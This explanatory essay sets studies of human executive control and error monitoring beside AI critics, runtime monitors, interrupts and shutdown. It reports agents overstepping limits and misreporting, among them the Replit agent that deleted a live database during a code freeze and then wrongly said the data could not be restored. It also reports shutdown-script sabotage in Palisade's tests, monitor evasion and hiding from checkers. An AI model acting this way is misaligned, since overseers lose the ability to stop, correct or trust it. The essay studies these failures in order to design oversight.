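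The experiment also can't show that the check has to be separate, because the version without the Monitor had no check. A direct test would compare the Monitor with a single call that proposes a move and then checks it. Separate weights can't explain the benefit, since every module used the same model. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the 2025 *Nature Communications* version of the work, gives a different reason for the division, which is that language models can often do each of these jobs on its own but struggle to coordinate them.

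The comparison with the brain is loose. In conflict monitoring theory, the anterior cingulate detects competition between responses, whereas the planner's Monitor compares a proposed move with written rules. The evidence that the cingulate detects conflict is also mixed. The planner's success therefore doesn't support any particular theory of the prefrontal cortex.

Mondal and colleagues also examined one run in which the planner failed on six problems. The Monitor made no mistakes in that run, but in five of the six failures the planner returned to a position it had already visited. Each move was legal, so checking moves one at a time could not reveal these loops; detecting them requires a record of earlier positions.

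### An agent that checks for loops

dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, added such a record to an agent that carries out school science tasks in a simulated world by writing commands. A small, fast model proposes most actions, and a larger, slower one makes plans when the fast model gets stuck.

The researchers added a gate, ordinary program code that compares each action with the list of actions currently possible. The gate repairs small mismatches and drops anything else that isn't on the list. After each step, more code checks for signs that the agent is stuck, such as repeated actions that have no effect. If it finds any, a critic writes a short list of corrective actions, which must also pass the gate. The critic is the same language model as the slow planner and can run at most three times per attempt.

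| Version of the agent | Average score (out of 100) | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 51.7 | 24.0% |
| With a memory of earlier attempts | 53.8 | 26.9% |
| With the gate and up to three critic calls | 64.3 | 41.3% |
| With memory, the gate and up to three critic calls | 64.6 | 43.2% |

The gate probably accounts for most of the improvement. It dropped an average of 20 actions per attempt, while the critic ran only 1.35 times. But the researchers didn't test the gate without the critic, so they couldn't measure how much each contributed.

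When dos Santos and Oliveira raised the limit on critic calls from three to six, the average score fell from 64.3 to 53.0, almost back to the level of the basic agent. They conclude that reflection must be limited, since a critic that steps in too often can interrupt a sequence of actions that was going well. They did not test a critic with no limit.

The extra calls are unlikely to explain the whole drop in the short-task score, from 81.5 to 62.7. Raising the limit can directly affect only attempts that had already used the three calls previously allowed. The critic ran an average of 0.67 times per short attempt, so at most 22 percent of these attempts could have reached that limit. Even if 22 percent did, they would have had to lose about 84 points out of 100 on average to account for the drop. Chance differences between runs may explain part of it, or the count may have left out some calls.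 The result is a reason to test how often a critic should run, but it is weak evidence of how much harm extra calls do.

### When a critic helps

A critic's value depends on which errors it misses. In an invented example, a generator gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and corrects every error its critic points out. A critic that misses 20 percent of the errors leaves 20 wrong answers, so the error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent. A critic that misses 70 percent, because it shares the generator's blind spots, lowers it only to 7 percent. Both critics might do equally well on another model's errors, so developers need to test a critic on the errors of the generator it will check.

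A critic can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. If the second critic rejects 5 percent of the 900 correct answers, the generator has to redo 45. If it gets 30 of these wrong the second time, the new errors cancel out the 30 that the critic caught.

Critics are most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 times 97 is right. In the Tower of Hanoi, checking that a move is legal takes one comparison, while finding a good move takes planning. But a critic judging whether a contract clause is enforceable needs much of the same legal knowledge as the generator.

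Even when checking is hard, a critic can help if it has information that the generator lacked. Running the generator's code can show that the code crashes, and a search engine can find a document that contradicts the answer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a comparison of correction methods, found that models improved both with and without outside resources, but more steadily with them.

Training can supply some of this information in advance. A trained verifier is a critic that has learned from examples of right and wrong answers. It can be a separate model or part of the generator. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes ReVISE, a verifier that is part of the generator. ReVISE's developers found that repeated refinement made the output worse under some conditions.

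A critic whose task is no easier than the generator's, and who has no extra information, can still help if it makes different mistakes from the generator. It is harder to tell whether their mistakes differ, particularly when the generator is its own critic.

### Models that check their own answers

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models were poor at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback. This could be because the models lacked the information needed to detect their errors, or because they had it and failed to use it.

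Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. A wrong statement, such as "1 + 1 is 3," appeared either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message must have the knowledge needed to correct it in its own reply.

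Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after the user's error and 28 percent after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The average across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5 percent. One of Luria's patients with frontal damage was likewise better at judging other people's errors than his own.

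The models' training probably explains much of this. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of example answers used for training. The typical answer contained none in five collections for ordinary models and 170 in one collection for reasoning models. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76 percent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89 percent without any training. In reasoning models, the same word is unusually common just before a loop, so encouraging a model to reconsider does not always help.

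These results concern errors that Tsui inserted, many of which were easy to recognise. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these to the models as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest.

Running the same model again as a critic, with its answer presented as someone else's, can remove its tendency to leave its own errors uncorrected. This corrected about one in ten or fewer of the models' real errors. Correcting the rest required new information, better training or a model with different weaknesses.

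Other results on self-correction are somewhat more encouraging. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that inserted errors into models' unfinished reasoning. Every model recovered some of the time, even without special training to do so, but all except the reasoning model R1 became clearly less accurate. Models may correct errors more easily partway through a calculation than after they have given an answer.

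### Mistakes that models share

A critic that uses a different model may still make the same mistakes as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models from one public collection of test results and smaller groups from two other sources. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Replacing a weak critic with a strong one may therefore reduce errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may match the generator's.

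Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. The rate depends on how often each model is wrong and how closely their errors coincide:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims, the other accepts 5 percent, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5 percent. The maximum is 5 percent, reached when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

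Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five sets of claims. In their written answers, pairs of models both accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims. The rate fell to 9.1 percent when the researchers instead used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for written answers.

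Choosing a critic from a different company, as many developers would, may do little to prevent shared errors. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so testing the particular pair is more informative than knowing who made the models.

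Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. The researchers gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models accept both, they share an error. This check misses the error when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because each model is then self-consistent and the two agree. A classifier trained to find shared errors did well on familiar kinds of claims but much worse on new ones.

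Adding more critics helps only as far as they bring independent judgements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence related to another, for instance whether it contradicted it. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

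where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge clearly beat the panel.

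Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about what the question means. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and in half of the cases where every judge was wrong, the judges marked a contradiction where most people did not. The judges may use a broader definition of contradiction than most people do.

That explanation is less likely for legal questions with a fixed answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. The vote missed some of these correct answers because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

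*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. It compared three models from different companies on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But surprises affect people too, so they can't easily explain the whole difference unless the people faced more predictable questions.

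### What a runtime monitor reads

A runtime monitor can look for trouble in the generator's output, in its written reasoning or in the network's internal activity.

The output includes everything the generator does, such as writing messages and issuing commands. A monitor that reads this output works with any model, but the purpose of a single command may be unclear. An agent that deletes a file could be tidying up or destroying evidence of a mistake.

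The agent's written reasoning can reveal its purpose. If the agent has just written that the file records a failed test and that the user should not see it, a second language model can read this and raise an alarm. This kind of monitor depends on the agent writing down the relevant reasoning.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expect this to become less reliable because models do more of their thinking without putting it into words as they improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

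Monitors that read internal activity do not need the generator to write anything down. The simplest are probes like those of Gorbett and colleagues. At each step, the network represents the text as a long list of numbers, and a linear probe turns these into a single score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + b

The h values are the numbers inside the network. The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The generator has already computed the h values, so the probe adds very little computation.

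These monitors differ much as Levelt's and Nozari's accounts of speech monitoring do. In Levelt's account, a second system checks the planned words, while in Nozari's the production system itself supplies the warning. A probe has the same weakness as Nozari's monitor. If the generator's internal activity doesn't distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one, the probe can't either, whatever its weights.

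Developers can combine probes with a language model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research newsletter, describes probes from Google DeepMind that detected misuse as well as or better than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probes passed only 8 percent of the traffic on to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, so the probes must have been right in some cases that Flash would have got wrong.

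### Rare harms and false alarms

When loops are rare, most of a loop detector's alarms are wrong, and the same can be true of a much more accurate monitor for rare harms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 95 percent of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless ones. The table shows the results over a million actions.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
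| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, so a person who investigates them will find more than 100 false alarms for every real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. If one action in 100 were harmful, about half of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

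The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. An alarm that only sends a record to a second monitor may cost a fraction of a penny, but one that blocks the action can make an agent useless. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has an 87 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm, if the alarms are independent.

A second monitor can remove many of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first and reviews all 10,094 alarms. If its errors are independent, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the confirmed alarms will be real. If it instead repeats half of the first monitor's false alarms, it will confirm about 5,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2 percent of the confirmed alarms will be real. In both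 cases, the second monitor will reject about five real alarms.

These calculations treat the rates as known, but developers have to estimate them. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, they need at least tens of thousands of harmless actions. Harmful examples are harder to collect because they are rare, and invented ones may be easier to detect than real ones.

### Monitors in use at AI companies

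OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models in several stages when they are used internally. Probes of internal activity come first, followed by a language model that reviews what the agent has done, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds. This order suits the base-rate problem, because monitors that use little compute can examine everything and leave fewer cases for those that use more.

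OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It tests the monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. It also discusses how to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide what they are doing, which is a risk when developers train a generator against its checker.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists monitoring as one of several safeguards, alongside training models to behave well, running them in closed test environments and blocking some uses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring as one of three sources of evidence about whether a model behaves as intended, along with fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Each source has limits, so a monitor that raises no alarms is not enough to show that a model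 is safe.

Anthropic also uses monitors based on its research into what happens inside its models. Some of the tools behind them translate internal activity into text that a person or another model can read. They can add evidence that outputs and written reasoning don't contain, but according to Lindsey, the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Most of this information comes from the companies that built the monitors. In 2026, outside reviewers examined one company's monitoring and found gaps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish figures on how well they can oversee and intervene in what their agents do. Anthropic has released a first set of its own figures and plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to its internal systems and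 data.

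## Stopping an action already under way

A monitor's alarm prevents harm only if something stops the action in time. Psychologists use the stop-signal task to measure how quickly people can stop. A person sees an arrow and presses the left or right button as fast as possible. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal such as a cross or a tone appears shortly after the arrow, and the person has to cancel the press.

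The two echoing patients with progressive supranuclear palsy passed a go/no-go test, but that test measures something slightly different from stopping an action already under way. Eagle and Baunez (2010) explain in *Is there an inhibitory-response-control system in the rat?* that a go/no-go test shows whether a person can hold back a response before starting it, while the stop-signal task shows how fast they can cancel one they have already started.

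### A race between going and stopping

A successful stop leaves nothing to time, because the person does nothing. In 1984 Logan and Cowan got round this by treating each trial as a race. The arrow starts a go process, the stop signal starts a stop process, and whichever finishes first decides what happens. A response escapes if it finishes before the stop process:

P(respond) = P(go time < signal delay + stopping time)

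Suppose a person's go times form a bell curve around 450 milliseconds, with about two-thirds of them between 350 and 550, and the person needs 200 milliseconds to stop.

| Delay before the stop signal | Stop process finishes at | Responses that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 350 ms | 16% |
| 250 ms | 450 ms | 50% |
| 350 ms | 550 ms | 84% |

Researchers estimate how long stopping takes from how often people fail to stop. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, recommend adjusting the delay between the go and stop signals throughout the test. The delay usually increases by 50 milliseconds after each successful stop and decreases by 50 milliseconds after each failure, until people fail to stop about half the time. The stop process must then be finishing at about the median go response time. If that median is 450 milliseconds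 and the delay is 250 milliseconds, stopping takes about 200 milliseconds.

The calculation assumes that the two processes run independently, and it becomes unreliable if people slow down to wait for the signal. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check that the responses people fail to stop are faster than those made when there is no signal, since slow responses should be stopped in time.

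A person can also fail because the stop process never starts, which researchers call a trigger failure. If this happens on a share f of trials, then

P(respond) = f + (1 − f) × P(go time < signal delay + stopping time)

With f at 16 percent, the person in the example would fail to stop 58 percent of responses at a delay of 250 milliseconds. To stop half of them, the person would need the signal earlier, at about 226 milliseconds. The usual calculation would then give a stopping time of 224 milliseconds, which is 24 milliseconds slower than before, even though the stop process is just as fast.

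### The proposed stopping circuit

In 2003 Adam Aron and colleagues reported that patients with damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus took longer to stop an action, while patients with damage to the left side did not. Aron, Robbins and Poldrack (2014), in *Right inferior frontal cortex*, describe this region as part of a brake that can slow, pause or stop it.

The brake is thought to work through the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps hold back movement. Damage there can cause violent, uncontrolled movements. A direct route from the frontal cortex would suit rapid stopping. *Locus coeruleus integrity correlates with inhibitory functions of the fronto-subthalamic ‘hyperdirect’ pathway* gives a speed of about 7 metres per second for the fibres from the cortex to the subthalamic nucleus, compared with 1.5 for those to the striatum, another part of the basal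 ganglia. At those speeds, a signal would travel ten centimetres in about 14 milliseconds along the faster fibres and 67 along the slower ones.

The same study found that people with more activity in the right subthalamic nucleus stopped faster. But those with more activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus stopped more slowly, the opposite of an earlier result in young adults.

Damage to the left side of the brain can also lead people to respond when they should not. In *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition*, Swick, Ashley and Turken (2008) gave a go/no-go task to 12 patients with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus and a neighbouring area, and the patients made more of these errors than controls. Aron and colleagues reply that the patients may have had trouble keeping in mind which letter to ignore. A go/no-go task can't easily separate that problem from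 a failure to inhibit the response.

### A brake or a detector

Stop signals are rare and important, so the right inferior frontal gyrus might respond to any important signal, not only one that calls for stopping. Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues (2010), in *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus*, tested this by scanning 14 people who saw left and right arrows, some followed by an up arrow. In one block of trials, participants silently counted the up arrows, in another they pressed a button when one appeared, and in the last they treated it as a stop signal.

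The region became more active after up arrows in all three blocks. It was no more active when people had to stop than when they had to press, although stopping was much harder. People made an average of 14 errors in the stopping block and fewer than one in the pressing block. Hampshire and colleagues concluded that the region detects important signals in general.

Aron and colleagues answer this kind of result by arguing that any important signal during an action briefly engages the brake, whether or not the task calls for stopping. In a similar experiment, a signal to press again slowed the press people were already making. Brain scans can't show whether the brake affected behaviour, so activity in the pressing block may still have reflected braking.

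Recordings from the subthalamic nucleus support the idea of an automatic brake. In *A cortico-subthalamic circuit rapidly engages and releases inhibition of specific movements*, Soh, Hervault and colleagues (2026) studied 15 people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in this nucleus as treatment. The participants pressed buttons with both hands. Sometimes they received a signal and had to stop both hands, stop only one, or ignore it and carry on.

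All three signals quickly triggered the same bursts of activity, which researchers associate with braking. When both hands had to stop, the activity stayed high for more than a second. Otherwise it soon fell, which let the remaining movement continue. Even a signal that people only had to ignore raised their average response time from 673 to 809 milliseconds.

If every important signal engages the brake, however, researchers will struggle to separate braking from detection using scans and recordings. Studies of patients provide a better test. Aron and colleagues cite one in which people responded to every digit except 3. Of six patients with damage to the right inferior frontal region, four failed to hold back on at least 60 percent of the 3s. Years later, two of them still had this problem but performed normally when asked to respond only to the rare digit. They could evidently detect it,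 although two patients are too few to settle the matter.

*Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation* (Choo, Matzke and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original study of stopping time with 16 patients who had damage to this region, but allowed for trigger failures, in which the stop process fails to start. These failures occurred on 16 percent of the patients' stop trials, compared with 3 percent in matched healthy people and 2 percent in patients with damage elsewhere.

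By the usual calculation, the patients took 307 milliseconds to stop and the healthy people 231. Once Choo and colleagues allowed for trigger failures, the difference shrank from 76 milliseconds to about 35, and the data were compatible with almost no difference. When the patients' brains produced the early frontal activity associated with stopping, the usual activity over the movement areas followed, so the patients could apparently carry out a stop once it had begun.

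Choo and colleagues attribute the trigger failures to poor attention. A trigger failure can also happen when a person notices the signal but doesn't turn it into a command to stop. Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke (2025), in *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway*, mention both explanations. Among their 113 healthy adults, those with more trigger failures had less activity around the subthalamic nucleus when they stopped successfully. Stopping time had little relation to brain activity.

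The proposed "pause-then-cancel" model combines parts of both views. In this model, the inferior frontal gyrus briefly pauses all movement after any unexpected signal. The pre-supplementary motor area, on the upper inner surface of the frontal lobes, then cancels the movement if necessary.

Kemp, Salomoni and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping*, tested 28 healthy people and found a pattern that fits this model. The pre-supplementary area was more active when people had to stop one hand than when they had to ignore a signal, but the inferior frontal gyrus did not show this difference. However, the researchers measured blood flow from outside the skull, using a method that reaches only about 1.5 centimetres into the brain and may have missed a small difference.

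Other researchers doubt that stopping needs two stages. *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* reports that general suppression of movement was enough by itself to end an action. *Has stopping stopped making sense?* argues that a separate cancelling stage seems redundant if the pause has already stopped the movement.

The right inferior frontal gyrus probably helps initiate stopping, but the evidence that this is its only function is weak. Even Aron and colleagues think triggering the brake requires a monitor, possibly in another part of the frontal lobes.

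### A tone that prompts a review

An interrupt can also help without cancelling anything. *Rehabilitation of executive function* (Manly and colleagues, 2002) describes ten people with brain injuries who took the Hotel test, which is based on the tasks that Shallice and Burgess gave their patients. The test consists of five hotel jobs. *The effects of a Self-Alert Training (SAT) program in adults with ADHD* describes a version in which the jobs include checking guests' bills, sorting money and proofreading a leaflet.

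Manly and colleagues gave people 15 minutes to do some of each of five jobs, which together would have taken more than an hour to finish. Dividing the time evenly would allow three minutes per job. The patients with brain damage did worse than healthy people of similar age and IQ, often because they stayed on one job and left too little time for the others.

The patients also did the test with occasional tones, which were a cue to think about the overall goal and didn't indicate which job to do next. The patients did significantly better with the tones, and on important measures no longer differed significantly from the healthy group. There were only ten patients, so this doesn't prove that their performance became normal.

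The improvement suggests that the patients' problem was goal neglect. The tone could help without being triggered by an error or indicating the right answer, because the patients could work out what to do once they stopped to think.

The equivalent for an AI agent would be a program that pauses it every so often and prompts it to compare its recent actions with the original task. This could help an agent that has spent an hour on one part of a job and neglected the rest. It would not help an agent that has misunderstood the task, because the agent would compare its work with the wrong goal.

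A fixed timer also interrupts an agent that is working well. The program could instead interrupt when the agent seems uncertain or has used a lot of computing time. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) lists the combination of uncertainty, resource allocation, interruption and stopping as one of five gaps remaining in the language agents it reviewed.

### The race in an AI agent

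The race model also applies to an agent that acts on a computer. A harmful action escapes if it finishes before the monitor can detect it and something can halt it:

P(action completes) = P(action time < detection time + halting time)

In this invented example, an agent wrongly deletes 10,000 customer records. All three times start from zero. Detection time runs from the start of the action, and halting time runs from the alarm.

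| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The agent sends the command to delete the records |
| 0.5 seconds | The database finishes deleting them |
| 2 seconds | The monitor raises an alarm |
| 3 seconds | The program halts the agent |

The halt came 2.5 seconds too late. Even an instant response to the alarm would have failed, because the deletion had already finished. If the database had deleted only 100 records a second, a halt at the same moment would have saved 9,700 records.

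Missing an action altogether is a monitor's equivalent of a trigger failure. If a monitor misses 5 percent of harmful actions, the system can stop at most 95 percent of them, however quickly it halts.

Requiring approval beforehand avoids the race, because the program holds the command until a person or a monitor has checked it. This matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment, publishing a password or deleting the only copy of a file, because a later halt might prevent the next such action but can't reverse one that has already happened.

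Checking every action this way would be slow. If an agent takes 200 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checks add 100 minutes. If only four are irreversible and the person checks only those, the checks add two minutes. But the program then has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and any it misses would go through unchecked.

Developers can also make more actions reversible. If deleted records stay in a recycling bin for a day, a person has 24 hours instead of half a second to notice a mistake.

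The recordings by Soh and colleagues suggest another way to limit the disruption from false alarms. The brain seems to brake briefly after any important signal, then release the brake if there is no need to stop. A program could likewise pause an agent at the first sign of trouble, run a slower check, and let it continue if the check finds nothing. This is a reasonable design whether or not the brain works this way. However, a pause comes too late for a command that has already finished.

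### What a halt reaches

"Stopping an agent" can mean several things. Most of them work from outside the model, but whether asking it to stop works depends on how it responds.

| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Everything on that machine | Jobs on other machines |
| Removing permissions | New actions that need those permissions | Jobs that other systems have already accepted |
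| Stopping generation | New text, and so new commands | Programs that the agent has already started |
| Asking the model to stop | Whatever the model stops in response | Anything it goes on doing |

Shutting an agent down immediately is not always the safest way to stop it. If the agent is moving money between two accounts, a sudden halt could leave the money withdrawn from one but not yet paid into the other. A well-designed interrupt either reverses a short operation like this or lets it finish.

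A request to stop only adds text to the prompt. It has to outweigh everything that favours continuing, as in Norman and Shallice's account of how people stop themselves.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should make no more changes. Despite this instruction, the agent ran commands that deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand companies.

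The agent then wrote, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. This changed what the agent could reach, so the protection no longer depended on whether it followed an instruction. Lemkin had given his order before the deletion, but the agent still had permission to act against it, so a faster interrupt would not have solved the problem.

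### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when a user cuts a model's reasoning short or corrects it. They gave open models mathematics and programming problems and interrupted the models at points between 10 and 90 percent of the way through their usual reasoning. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

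In one test, the researchers inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model had to answer at once. Models generally did better the later they were interrupted. On harder problems, however, an early interruption could make the answer up to ten times as long as usual, because the model kept reasoning inside it. On programming problems, it often did this in code comments.

The marker closed one section of the text, but the program kept running the model to generate more. To stop the computation, the program has to stop running the model or limit the length of its answer.

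In another test, Wu and colleagues only asked the models to hurry. This did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call "panic". Accuracy fell by up to 30 percent.

The researchers also interrupted models with a correction to the problem, for example that scores start at 1, not 0. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the correction came late. Models often treated the correction as possibly wrong and continued with the original problem, even though they had been instructed to expect updates. For updates that came 30 percent of the way through, Wu and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the errors to this kind of doubt.

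After the correction, the researchers inserted a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This fully solved the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions but only partly on the harder ones. The doubt is partly useful, since an agent that accepts every correction would also accept a false one from an attacker. A better system would let the agent confirm who sent the correction.

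The models were fairly small and worked on self-contained problems, and Wu and colleagues could not interrupt the reasoning of commercial models in the same way. The experiments also did not test whether an agent would stop a harmful action. But they show that a model can solve a problem well without interruption and still handle an interruption badly.

### Learning to avoid interruption

Repeated interruptions can affect what an agent learns. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, because its trips outside often end without a reward.

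Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. They treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's own choice of action. Whether an agent is safely interruptible then depends on how it learns from the actions it was forced to take.

Suppose the robot earns 6 for sorting and 10 for fetching, but a person interrupts half its trips outside, and interrupted trips earn nothing. A learning method called Sarsa values a step by what the robot actually does next, including what the person makes it do. It values going out at (10 + 0) / 2 = 5, so the robot learns to stay in. Another method, Q-learning, values a step by the best action available next, so it values going out at 10 and the robot still prefers to fetch boxes.

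Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa isn't but can be modified to become so. The result is useful for agents that learn from repeated interruptions, but it doesn't cover a language model that reads about a coming shutdown and infers that the shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task.

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down partway through a task. The models solved simple mathematics problems by running commands on a computer. Partway through, they received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down, and they could edit the shutdown script. In early tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow itself to be shut down. In later tests with more models, the rate reached 97 percent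 in some conditions.

Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the models had received conflicting instructions, since they could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade also found that how often models allowed the shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instructions and where they appeared in the prompt.

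The sabotage is therefore weak evidence that the models were acting to preserve themselves. They may have been trying to finish the task, like the imagined agent that attacks a stranger's project to complete its test. Either way, anyone who needs to stop the agent has the same problem. A rule requiring a model to accept shutdown could reduce that problem if training makes the model follow it reliably. But the models in these tests could resist only because they could edit the shutdown script, and a developer can put that script where the agent cannot access it.

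## The argument from patients to a separate executive module

### The argument and its forerunner

Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, use patients with frontal damage to argue that AI agents need a separate executive part. Their paper is about personal agents, which look after someone's files, messages and appointments. Its main claim is that these agents should run on the person's own devices and not in a data centre. The part of the case that comes from neurology has four steps:

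- People with prefrontal damage still speak fluently and keep their knowledge, but they can't plan or carry out a task with many steps.
- Control must therefore be a separate part of the brain from knowledge.
- Language models are in the same state as these patients, since they know a great deal but their plans break down over long sequences of actions.
- A working agent therefore needs a separate executive.

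In Tian and colleagues' proposed design, the executive is mostly the program around the model. It stores the agent's tasks, memories and skills, divides goals into steps and chooses tools. One module, an "artificial anterior cingulate cortex", checks for conflicts, errors and signs that the agent has drifted from its task. Tian and colleagues expect small models to need this module most, because a large model can often recover from a bad step by using its broader knowledge.

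Delay is a reason to run the executive on the user's own device, regardless of the evidence from patients. Tian and colleagues estimate that an agent commonly takes 50 to 100 actions to finish a task, and that a remote server adds 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to each. The total delay is therefore 10 to 50 seconds.

The comparison with the prefrontal cortex predates today's agents. In *Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex* (2020), Jacob Russin, Randall O'Reilly and Yoshua Bengio pointed out that deep learning struggled with reasoning, learning rules and planning, abilities that neuroscientists associate with this region. They suggested that engineers could borrow some of the region's computational principles. Their proposal is more modest than the argument from patients because it starts from how a healthy brain works and doesn't need language models to resemble patients.

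### Knowledge kept and control lost

Some patients fit the description well. Shallice and Burgess studied three people who scored well on tests of language and intelligence but could not divide their time among a few simple tasks. In a card-sorting study by Stuss and colleagues, many patients could name the rules they failed to follow.

Prefrontal damage doesn't always have this effect, though Tian and colleagues write as if it did. Anderson and colleagues found patients with extensive frontal damage who sorted cards normally, and others with no frontal damage who failed. Control can also fail in part. Roberts and Husain's patient had trouble switching between actions but could still hold an action back. An engineer who wants to copy "the executive" has to decide which of these abilities to copy.

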